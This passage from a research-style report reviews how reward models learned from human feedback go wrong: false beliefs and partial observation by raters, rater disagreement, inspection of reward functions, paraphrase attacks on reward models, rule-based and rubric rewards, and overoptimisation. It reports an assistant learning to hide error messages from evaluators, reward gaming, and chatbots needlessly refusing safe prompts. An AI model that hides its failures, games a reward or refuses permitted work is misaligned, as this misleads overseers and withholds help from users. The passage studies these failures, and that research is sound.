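The rewards the researchers used to calculate the best routes show how a false belief could affect a reward model. The penalty was 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and a step beside a hole on slippery ground had a one-in-three chance of causing a fall. Without discounting, someone who believes the ground is slippery should accept a detour of up to 33 steps to avoid one such step. If the ground is actually stable and the learning method assumes that the person knows this, the method can fit the detour only by inferring that the person dislikes edges or likes long routes.

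Shaheen and colleagues didn't fit a reward model, and their messages were more drastic than most real misunderstandings. They warn that letting people watch the result may not always correct a false belief. For example, a cautious person may stop a robot before it takes the step that would have shown that the ground is safe.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even someone who understands the environment may not see everything the machine did. Nexi's trainer sometimes had information that the software lacked, but people evaluating a computer assistant often have less information than it does. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically, assuming that evaluators compare the average values they expect given what they can see.

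In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can run a command that hides error messages, while the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose that stopping without attempting the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The log looks the same after a hidden failure as it does if the assistant stopped. An evaluator who thinks both equally likely values that log at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. Training on this feedback therefore favours hiding errors, even though the evaluator dislikes hidden failures most. It stops favouring this only if the evaluator, on seeing such a log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6 (83%).

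Feedback can also favour unnecessary evidence of success. For example, if a successful installation normally prints no message, training may favour long logs showing that it worked, even though the evaluator would rather not read them.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is actually worse must fail in at least one of two basic ways. The evaluator overestimates it more than the best policy, which they call deceptive inflating, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. This follows because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and this difference must be larger for the worse policy. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that each situation always produces the same observation.

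A learning method that knows what evaluators see and believe can sometimes recover the true values. It does so in the example with unwanted logs but not in the one with hidden errors, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were switched off. The feedback determines only an average of the values of those two cases, so the method may give hiding errors an arbitrarily high value, and more comparisons of the same logs would not help.

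### Disagreement between raters

Raters also disagree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to 300 prompts, and their agreement with one another was close to 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people's agreement with their own earlier choices was 68%, but the two studies used different answers and instructions, so the figures don't show that people agree more with others than with themselves. Language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could come from shared habits as well as from accuracy.

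Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two data sets tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the labels depend on which raters developers keep, but not that the remaining labels are closer to what the developers intended.

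Careful experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreements among mental-health experts to their different professional frameworks and values. Averaging their scores could produce a standard that none of them holds. Some prompts also have more than one good answer, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling preferences into a single target can hide this. Researchers need many ratings of the same answers to distinguish such cases from rating mistakes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected such ratings for open-ended questions, both as scores from 1 to 5 and as comparisons.

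### From feedback to a policy

How much worse the final policy will be depends on the measured error in the feedback, but also on how much the actions differ in quality and how the machine uses the feedback, as the loop in the study by Ho and colleagues shows.

A reward model's fit to feedback is not enough to show how well a policy trained on it will perform. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten robot-control and driving environments. The reward models' prediction errors on held-out feedback fell during training for every kind, even with added noise. But the policies trained on those models differed widely in performance, and the best kind of feedback varied between environments. The feedback came from a program that knew the true reward,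 so it did not include the false beliefs or changing standards found in people.

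## Direct inspection of learned reward functions

Low prediction error doesn't show how a policy will turn out, so researchers have also examined reward models directly, before any machine acts on them. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue for this because it is often unclear, when a policy fails, whether the reward model was wrong or training didn't find a good policy for it. They also expect reward functions to be simpler than policies. For example, a visitor to a city may be unable to predict a local driver's next turn but can still predict that the car will reach the airport.

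### Three ways to examine a reward model

A sensitivity map shows how much the predicted reward changes when each part of the input changes. One version uses the gradient, which is the change in the prediction for a very small change in each pixel. Another blurs one patch at a time, which works better when the relevant objects cover many pixels. Either map can suggest which information a model uses, but not how. A map can also miss information the model uses. Suppose a robot vacuum has two drop sensors, and its reward model gives "go on" a low score if either detects a drop. When both detect one, changing either reading alone makes no difference, so the map would suggest that neither sensor matters.

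Researchers can construct an input for which they know the right answer and compare that answer with the model's prediction. This can test a specific suspicion about the model, but it takes more work and finds only the faults they thought to look for. The machine may also never encounter the constructed input.

Exhaustive scoring means calculating the model's prediction for every case in a limited set. Nexi's heat maps came close to this, because only two numbers described each situation. Researchers don't need to suspect a particular fault beforehand, but the number of cases grows quickly. For example, the Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words, parts of words or symbols), so a prompt has about 128,000 possible one-token answers and about 16 billion two-token answers.

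### A model that rewarded a missing goal

Michaud and colleagues tried the first two methods on a gridworld, a simulated world of squares shown as an 11 by 11 pixel greyscale image. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers used regression to train a neural network to predict these rewards from moves recorded from an expert policy. The network received the images from before and after each move.

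The true rule requires both images because an agent standing on the goal hides it. The first image shows where the goal is, and the second shows whether the agent is now there. But the gradient map showed that the prediction depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers suspected that the network had instead learned to output 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 if one is, so they constructed three moves to check.

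| Constructed move | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results fit the suspected rule. The third shows that the network in effect subtracted reward for visible goals, so its prediction could fall well below 0.

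The true rule and the learned one always agreed in the training data, because there was exactly one goal and it disappeared from view only when the agent covered it. More data from the same world would not have distinguished the two rules, and the model would have looked nearly perfect in a test on unseen moves from that world.

The researchers then trained policies in a new world with goals in both corners. The learned model predicted a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, while the true rewards were 1 and 0. Even so, the policy trained on these predictions earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the true reward. Reaching either goal hid one of the two blocks, which raised the predicted reward to the highest value available, and getting there sooner avoided more of the small penalties. The best behaviour was therefore the same under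 the predicted rewards as under the true ones, as can happen with the equivalent reward functions described earlier.

Michaud and colleagues also describe, but did not build, a world in which this reward model would fail. It contains an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. With no goal in view, the predicted reward would be about 1, so a policy trained on the model would head for the object and earn a true reward of 0. Success in the two-goal world does not reveal this problem, because goals there can leave the agent's view but cannot be removed from the world.

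### Breakout and Seaquest

The same researchers fitted reward models to two Atari games. Each model received the last four frames (28,224 pixel values) and was trained to predict 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. The researchers then blurred patches of the image to find out which ones affected the prediction.

In Breakout, where a ball knocks out blocks, the model's reward prediction depended mostly on the position of the ball, which makes sense because a ball far from the blocks can't score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most important region was the score display. The games differ because Breakout updates the displayed score one step after the reward, too late to help the model. Seaquest updates it immediately, so a model can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without representing anything about submarines.

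When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, as expected from the maps. They then trained policies for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the learned reward. The table shows how much true reward each policy earned.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
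| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display reduced the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by 37% in Breakout, where the reward model's predictions had not changed, but by only 24% in Seaquest, where they had. The policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, although the display does not affect the true reward. Part of every drop must therefore come from something other than the display's effect on the reward, such as what the policy could see or chance differences between training runs. The maps correctly indicated which reward model's predictions would change, but not which policy would lose more return.

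Michaud and colleagues explain that these methods treat every change in a prediction as equally important, including changes that don't affect behaviour. The methods therefore raise many false alarms. They can also miss real faults, and the researchers warn against a false sense of security.

These models all learned from the true rewards, not from human feedback. Their labels had no mistakes, delays or disagreements, so the gridworld fault came from coverage alone. The researchers expected noisy and biased human data to produce less faithful models, but they did not test this. The Seaquest shortcut may be specific to games, because a person's approval is not normally displayed on the screen being judged. The researchers recommend removing the score before using Atari games to test reward learning.

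### Scoring every one-token answer

Scoring every token in a language reward model's vocabulary requires a question that one token can sensibly answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in the vocabularies of ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The researchers also asked for the "best" and "worst" thing ever.

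The models' scores differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. Another, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The first model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes, while the second gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

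*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up, traces part of this difference to the language models from which developers build reward models. It reports that Llama-based reward models favour words about agency (individual action), while Gemma-based ones favour words about communion (connection with others). The original language models already leaned the same way. Some of a reward model's predictions therefore reflect neither the feedback nor the intended rule.

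To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million of these choices and had the reward models score the same items, more than 7,000 in all, as answers to a similar question. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

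| Comparison | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models | 0.55 | About 78% |
| A reward model and the website's visitors | 0.29 | About 65% |

Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs. The highest-scoring item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics and the mind, for another. Odd results like these are to be expected, because the highest score is usually an overestimate.

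The website is a weak standard for the intended rule. Its visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and "which do you rank higher" is not quite the same question as "what is the greatest". Disagreement between models is stronger evidence, because two different rankings can't both match the same rule.

Christian and colleagues also found several biases, the most worrying of which concerns minority groups. Visitors to the website ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that such terms appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so training against harmful answers lowers their scores everywhere. Developers document their data too poorly to confirm this.

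Common words also tended to get higher scores. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word is, this effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". When the question asked for the best thing, most models distinguished more sharply between degrees of positive words than between degrees of negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, although only five models showed the reversal individually. The researchers suggest that reward models may be less able to distinguish between bad answers because developers usually ask raters which answer is better.

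One-token answers are a narrow test because chatbots normally write much longer replies, and a word that would be strange on its own can be appropriate in a sentence. The scores also don't show what a chatbot would do after training, since the chatbot may be very unlikely to produce most of these tokens.

Even slightly longer answers can score very differently. For the small Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.56, while "LOVE" with two asterisks on each side, which marks bold text, scored about twice as high, at 9.05. The researchers found this sequence with a search that uses gradients to repeatedly swap tokens. The search tries only some of the possible sequences, so it may miss others that score highly.

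### Rewording as a measure of jaggedness

To measure jaggedness in a language reward model, researchers can take a pair of answers that the model ranks correctly, reword them without changing their meaning, and check whether the model still ranks them correctly.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the RewardBench questions and tested ten leading reward models. For the paraphrase test, a language model rewrote the prompt and both answers. Another test changed one letter in 30% of the words to a character next to it on the keyboard. The table gives accuracy for seven of the models.

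| Reward model (parameters) | Original text | After paraphrasing | After typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2 (3 billion) | 90% | 76% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 91% | 75% | 87% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1 (8 billion) | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| QRM-Llama3.1 (8 billion) | 75% | 65% | 81% |
| InternLM2 (20 billion) | 88% | 80% | 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27 billion) | 83% | 68% | 66% |
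| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1 (70 billion) | 92% | 82% | 90% |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the larger models were not reliably more stable. A fall from 91% to 75% means the ranking changed for at least 16% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, because any pairs that changed from wrong to right would partly offset the fall.

Part of the fall may be justified, because a rewrite can blur the detail that made one answer better. Wu and colleagues asked the language model to keep the meaning exactly the same, but they checked only a few paraphrases by hand. In six of the seven models, typing errors caused a smaller fall than fluent rewording. Either these models depend heavily on phrasing, or the paraphrases changed the meaning more than intended.

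Wu and colleagues tested reward models by changing answers according to fixed rules. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. In a test designed to mislead the models, they added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. The comments don't affect what the programs do, but the smallest model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%, where guessing would give 50%.

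Their repair adds a second term to the usual squared error. If y′ is a paraphrase of answer y to prompt x, and h is the human rating, training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − h)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. If the rating is 4 and the model scores the answer at 4 and the paraphrase at 3, the first term is 0, but the second is 10 when α is 10, as the researchers set it. The next table compares a standard model with the repaired one, averaged over all the kinds of change.

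| Type of question | Standard: original / changed | Repaired: original / changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

The repair roughly halved the fall in accuracy on both kinds of chat question, even though most of the changes in the test were not paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original text by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety questions, the repaired model was less accurate both before and after the changes, so its smaller fall there did not mean it was better.

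On paraphrases alone, the benefit was uneven. The loss fell from 11.8 to 3.9 points on safety questions but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on difficult chat, and it rose slightly on reasoning.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a harsher test than reWordBench, whose paraphrases do not target any particular model. The test searches for rewordings on which a given model fails. The search uses gradients to find the five most influential tokens in each answer, and a language model rewrites the text at those points. These steps repeat until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. On a set of conversations about harmful requests, the search reversed 41% of the rankings that a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had got right. For two other reward models, the figures were 38% and 53%.

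These figures estimate how often a damaging paraphrase can be found, not how often an ordinary paraphrase does damage. The models had ranked only 53% to 64% of the original pairs correctly, so many of the scores may have been close to begin with. Some rewrites also changed the quality of the answer. In one published example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a careful rater might well mark down.

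The same researchers tried to repair the models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. One method suppresses the features that become unusually active on reworded text. The other learns a correction from all the features and adds it to the score. For the Skywork model, both methods left most of the damage from paraphrasing in place. Suppression restored 29.5% of the flipped rankings in the conversation test but spoiled 14.2% of the correct rankings on unchanged text. The learned correction restored 20.5% and spoiled 6.2%.

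Other repairs start from a specific bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched 50 pairs of answers for features that raise a model's score without improving the answer, and found six candidates. The researchers then had a language model add one such feature to the worse answer in each pair, and retrained the reward model to keep ranking the better answer first. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used similar retraining on rewritten answers to counter biases towards features such as length and vagueness. Such training can target a fault more precisely than general paraphrasing, but only after someone has identified the fault.

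Rewording a request can disrupt a reward model's judgement as much as rewording the answer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) changed only the wording of the instruction paired with a recorded robot movement. Some general-purpose vision-language models switched their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings under one kind of rewording. Models trained specifically to predict rewards for robot movements were considerably more consistent, and being larger did not by itself make a model robust.

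## Human labels and written rules compared in training a chatbot

The repairs above correct a reward model after it has learned something unwanted. Developers who can write down the intended rule can instead have a language model check each answer against it and use the result as the reward, which requires far fewer human ratings. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI compared this approach with ordinary human labelling in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024).

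The intended rule was a policy on unsafe requests in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The chatbot should respond to a request for malware with a hard refusal, which consists of a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If a user expresses a wish to self-harm, it should give a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings but declines to give methods. It should fully answer safe requests, even those that concern sensitive material, such as a request to classify a post as hate speech. The policy was a simplified example, but according to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4.

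### The hotline number

Mu and colleagues report that in one of their experiments, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. They use the case to illustrate what happens when instructions leave a point open and annotators have to rely on their own judgement.

A reward model fitted to such rankings would score answers higher for including the number, wherever the user lives. Developers often have to relabel the data or collect new data to correct this.

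The written rules cover this in a single statement that a soft refusal should not provide resources such as web links. Mu and colleagues also marked down a sample answer because it gave a US number. But written rules can have gaps too. Taken literally, this one would also discourage the chatbot from giving the right local number to a user who has said where they live.

### From a policy to a reward

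Mu and colleagues split the policy into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had observed that language models are more accurate when judging such narrow statements than when rating an answer against a whole policy.

A language model, called the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and replies yes or no to each statement. The software uses the probability of "yes" as a number, called a feature. Other features give the probability that the answer belongs to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". The rules for these classes depend on the kind of request, so an apology and refusal can be ideal for one prompt and unacceptable for another.

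The total reward adds the features to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here φ₁ to φ_N are the 18 to 23 features for that kind of request, and w₁ to w_N are their weights. To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known quality to each training prompt. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. For each pair of answers, the fitting procedure then reduces

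max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

This is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

One published prompt is a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The chatbot trained on human labels apologised and said it couldn't help, and Mu and colleagues graded this as an over-refusal. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards discussed the runner's skills and other factors, and they graded this answer as ideal. The table uses invented numbers and only two features to show how the formula could separate the two answers.

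| Answer | "Fully complies" (weight 2) | "Refuses" (weight −3) | Rule-based reward | Helpfulness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses base stealing | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.84 | 0.50 | 2.34 |
| Refuses | 0.01 | 0.97 | −2.89 | 0.30 | −2.59 |

When answers are scored on helpfulness alone, the good answer leads by only 0.2, and the fitting loss is 0.8. Adding the rule-based reward widens the lead to 4.93 and reduces the loss to zero.

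### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

The main comparison was between three large chatbots. The first learned only from data on helpfulness. The second also learned from human safety labels. To produce these, trained annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. The third used rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

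| Training | Answers with unsafe content | Safe prompts refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the percentage of answers without unsafe content and b is the percentage of safe prompts that the chatbot does not refuse. It is high only if both percentages are high.

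Each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8, so the 5.4-point lead over human labels is well beyond the margin of error, but the 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only chatbot is not. However, only 70 of the 353 test prompts called for a hard refusal, so the helpful-only chatbot had few chances to do harm. The researchers also tested the chatbots on 790 prompts that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On these prompts, the helpful-only chatbot gave unsafe answers 31% of the time, compared with 4% for rule-based rewards and 0.2% for human labels.

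F1 also gives similar weight to unsafe answers and needless refusals, which a developer may not want. Based on the figures in the table, the chatbot trained on human labels is the better choice for a developer who considers a percentage point of unsafe answers more than about 4.5 times as bad as a percentage point of needless refusals.

Most of its needless refusals were probably in the edge region. It refused only 4.5% of XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The human evaluation included the same 198 questions, so the higher refusal rate there must come largely from the other safe prompts, which the automatic filter had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged acceptable.

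### How accurate the grader was

To tune the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand: 268 to prompts that called for a full answer, 132 to prompts that called for a hard refusal and 118 to prompts that called for a soft refusal. They revised the instructions for each statement until the grader made few mistakes on these answers. The table shows the accuracy of four sizes of grader, and how often the resulting reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one.

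| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Accuracy on yes-or-no statements | Ranking errors, full answer required | Ranking errors, hard refusal required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance. It was right about whether an answer was insulting only 2% of the time, presumably because it almost always replied "yes". The rewards still produced far fewer ranking errors than that accuracy would suggest. One likely reason is that fitted weights can partly correct a consistent mistake, for instance by giving a negative weight to a feature that is usually graded backwards. The test answers were also written to differ clearly in quality, so ranking errors are probably more common among a chatbot's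 own answers.

The 93.6% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on the answers they had used for tuning. Accuracy also varied between statements. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. When the researchers trained medium-sized chatbots in further tests, larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

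### Other differences between the chatbots

Besides the source of their safety feedback, the human-label and rule-based chatbots differed in several ways that could explain part of the gap.

The first chatbot trained on the human data had refused every safe prompt in the evaluation because of the mix of examples in that data. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. The result would have been the same even if every rating had been correct, because the data contained too few refusals with low ratings. The instructions had called for varied answers without specifying how many should be refusals. The researchers then replaced one flawed answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about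 50, and all the results above use the repaired data. A better-balanced data set might have reduced needless refusals further.

The two chatbots also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began. One imitated the annotators' ideal answers, while the other imitated ideal answers written by a language model and checked by the grader. Mu and colleagues used automatic evaluation to test the effect of these examples on medium-sized chatbots.

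| Training of the medium-sized chatbot | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Human safety labels, reduced to 518 answers | 81.5 |
| Human safety labels | 85.7 |
| Helpfulness only | 89.9 |
| Rule-based rewards without the synthetic examples | 92.2 |
| Synthetic examples without rule-based rewards | 92.3 |
| Human safety labels plus rule-based rewards | 93.9 |
| Rule-based rewards and synthetic examples | 94.1 |

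The synthetic examples alone produced more than half of the full method's gain over the helpful-only chatbot, so part of the gap in the main comparison may come from the examples rather than the reward. But the rule-based rewards also helped on their own. Adding them to the human labels raised F1 by 8.2 points in a chatbot that had been trained to imitate the annotators' answers instead of the synthetic examples.

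The feedback also reached the chatbots in different ways. Human safety ratings made up about 1% of the data for a reward model, which then had to generalise from them. The rule-based reward graded every new answer directly during training. A separate fitting stage also set its weights so that the safety ranking would outweigh the helpfulness score, an adjustment the human ratings did not have.

Annotators decided which of the 5,871 training prompts called for a refusal, whereas the rule-based method used automatic labels. The automatic labels marked 2,855 prompts as safe to answer, compared with 2,679 under the human labels. Annotators agreed with 85% of the automatic "safe" labels. The difference in labels could explain a little of the gap between the two methods, because Mu and colleagues found in a separate test that changing the ratio of refusals to full answers involved a trade-off between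 safety and avoiding needless refusals.

The evaluation may also have favoured the rule-based chatbot. The automatic tests used many of the same graded statements as its training. The human evaluation avoided this, but the evaluators belonged to the team that had turned the policy into rules, so they probably interpreted the policy's unclear points the same way as the rule writers.

The researchers did not fit an ordinary reward model to the grader's verdicts or have people judge the same yes-or-no statements during training, either of which could have isolated the effect of human labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's whole rule-based procedure worked better on F1 than this set of human labels, but much weaker evidence that people's judgements caused the difference.

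The figure of 518 hand-labelled answers also understates the human work, because it leaves out writing the policy, designing the statements and repeatedly revising the grader's instructions. The comparison with the version that had only 518 human-labelled answers is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

### Rubric rewards

OpenAI applied one set of statements to many prompts. Later work often gives every prompt its own list of criteria, called a rubric. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and another model checks the answers against them. One version of the reward is

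reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a specified pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies their rubric to two invented answers. The long one calculates correctly but recommends the full 780, while the short one gives only "about 150 mEq".

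| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Long answer, 780 mEq | Short answer, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
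| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.36** |

The dangerous answer scores almost as high as the safe one. If a lenient grader also accepted its calculation, its reward would rise to 0.45, higher than the safe answer's. In a weighted sum, several minor merits can make up for a serious mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed weights. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps a weighted sum but allows non-negotiable criteria. An answer that breaks one gets a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric, however well it does on the rest.

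RUBAS trains agents, chatbots that can use tools such as file managers. Its rubrics cover the choice of tools, their inputs, the final reply and helpfulness. Ordinary programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model judges. This training cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%. With a simpler rule that mainly rewarded refusing harmful requests and using permitted tools, the score was 24.2%. Neither method used human ratings of the agent's behaviour, so the experiment does not repeat OpenAI's comparison.

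Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from people with rubrics from machines. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot in several ways and tested it on 1,000 medical prompts from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
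| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Machine-written rubrics matched human ones only when the model writing them was given a reference answer, so part of their quality came from that answer. The study gives no margins of error for these scores, so the 1.1-point lead over human-written rubrics may be due to chance.

### Agreement between machine-made rubrics and people

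Graders agree with people most often when judging a single criterion. For *RubricRL* (2025), which uses rubrics to train image generators, ten annotators examined 1,000 prompt-criterion pairs. They judged 98.1% of the criteria to be consistent with the prompt, and the grader's verdicts matched theirs in 94.8% of cases. But this test can't detect criteria that are missing from the rubric.

Loye and colleagues compared overall scores from rubrics written by GPT-5.1 with scores from the same rubrics after people had corrected criteria that were ambiguous, too lenient or inconsistent. They scored eight attempts at each of 200 training tasks with both versions and averaged the scores for each version. On a scale from −1 to 1, the averages differed by 0.115 per task, and the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter. The difference was smallest for harmful tasks (0.067) and largest for legitimate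 tasks in sensitive areas (0.186), where the right behaviour is less clear-cut.

When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times from the same instructions, the scores differed by 0.120 between versions, slightly more than they differed from scores under the human revision. That agreement with people may be overstated, because the revisers started from GPT-5.1's text and probably left much of it alone. Scores from rubrics that two other models wrote independently differed from those under the human version by 0.127 and 0.136.

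An average over eight attempts also hides how the attempts compare with each other, which matters most in this kind of training because an attempt is rewarded for scoring higher than the others at the same task. If the human-revised rubric gives two attempts 0.8 and 0.2, and the machine-made rubric gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are identical but the rubrics favour opposite behaviour.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics lead to the right choice between two answers. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs, and in many of these the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Ordinary reward models and language-model judges chose correctly about 40% to 50% of the time, and systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Accuracy was 27 percentage points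 higher with the experts' rubrics than with model-written ones.

Models were therefore much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. Zhang and colleagues found that the models handled explicit instructions well but often missed implied requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt mentions neither. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, since the researchers chose hard ones.

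Developers can also train a model to write rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) does this using prompts for which the better of two answers is already known, then trains a reward model to choose between answers using the generated rubric. If the known preferences reflect a habit like the annotators' liking for the US hotline, the rubric-writing model may include it as a criterion, but a person can then read the rubric and remove it.

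## Experiments that optimise against a learned reward

A reward based on human labels or a rubric can stop tracking quality once a policy has been trained hard enough to raise it. To find out when this overoptimisation begins, researchers train a policy against a proxy reward and regularly score its behaviour with a reference reward that is not used in training.

### Two curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with no mistakes by its own standard, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels.

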